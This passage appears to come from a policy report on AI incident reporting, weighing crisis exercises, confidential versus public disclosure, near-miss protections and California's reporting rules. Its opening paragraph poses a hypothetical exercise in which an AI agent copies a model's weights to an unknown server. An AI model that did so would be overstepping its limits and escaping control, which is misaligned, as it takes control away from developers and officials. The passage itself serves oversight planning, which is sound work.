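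Mazzoli and colleagues recommend crisis exercises and "fusion centers", where specialists combine data from several sources and turn it into advice. An AI exercise could begin with a mock report, late on a Friday, that an AI agent has copied a model's weights to an unknown server. Officials would have to work out who reads the report at that hour, what else to ask the company, which potential victims to warn and who has the power to give orders. If nobody has that power, the exercise would let officials find out before a real emergency.

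### Confidential reports and public scrutiny

The strongest reason to keep reports confidential is that companies will admit more. A company that discloses its risks publicly gains little credit and may attract criticism. *Unmitigated?* (2026) found that most of the large companies it studied publicly acknowledge no AI risks, so outsiders cannot tell a company that manages its risks quietly from one that ignores them. This is close to the opposite of what Grossman and Milgrom predicted, probably because few investors or regulators treat silence as a bad sign when nearly everyone is silent.

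Public scrutiny can lead companies to improve. Allmendinger and colleagues cite research showing that injuries at American mines fell after operators had to disclose their safety records in financial filings. They also cite a case in which AI providers reduced differences in their systems' accuracy across groups after an audit made those differences public. Outsiders can also find what officials overlook. After the Hugging Face break-in, academics, sceptics and employees of OpenAI and its competitors publicly discussed what remained unexplained. Arnold and Llerena expect the investigation to go much better as a result.

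The evidence from mines applies better to serious harm than to near misses. A mine operator cannot easily hide an injured miner, so publicity gives it a reason to prevent the next injury. But an AI company may respond to publicity by keeping quiet about failures that hurt nobody, since it can often hide them. This is a reason to publish reports of serious harm and give reports of near misses more protection.

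Some details should stay secret in either case. Participants in the workshop on risk modelling supported sharing general insights widely and detailed scenarios only with trusted technical bodies. After a break-in, for example, the public could learn which kind of safeguard failed and how long the developer took to notice, while only security agencies and the makers of the affected software learned the method of attack. The Frontier Model Forum (2026), an industry body, distinguishes sharing information from reporting incidents and wants each channel to have a precise purpose. Separating the two makes sense for urgent warnings, because a developer can then tell its rivals about a new method of attack before anyone has decided who was at fault.

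California keeps so much of its incident reporting secret that outsiders may be unable to tell when a report is missing. If the state published the number of serious incidents each developer had reported, an employee who knew of one could see whether the company had left it out. But a company might then look more dangerous than others only because it reported more honestly. That risk is greatest for near misses, so the state could publish a single industry-wide total for those.
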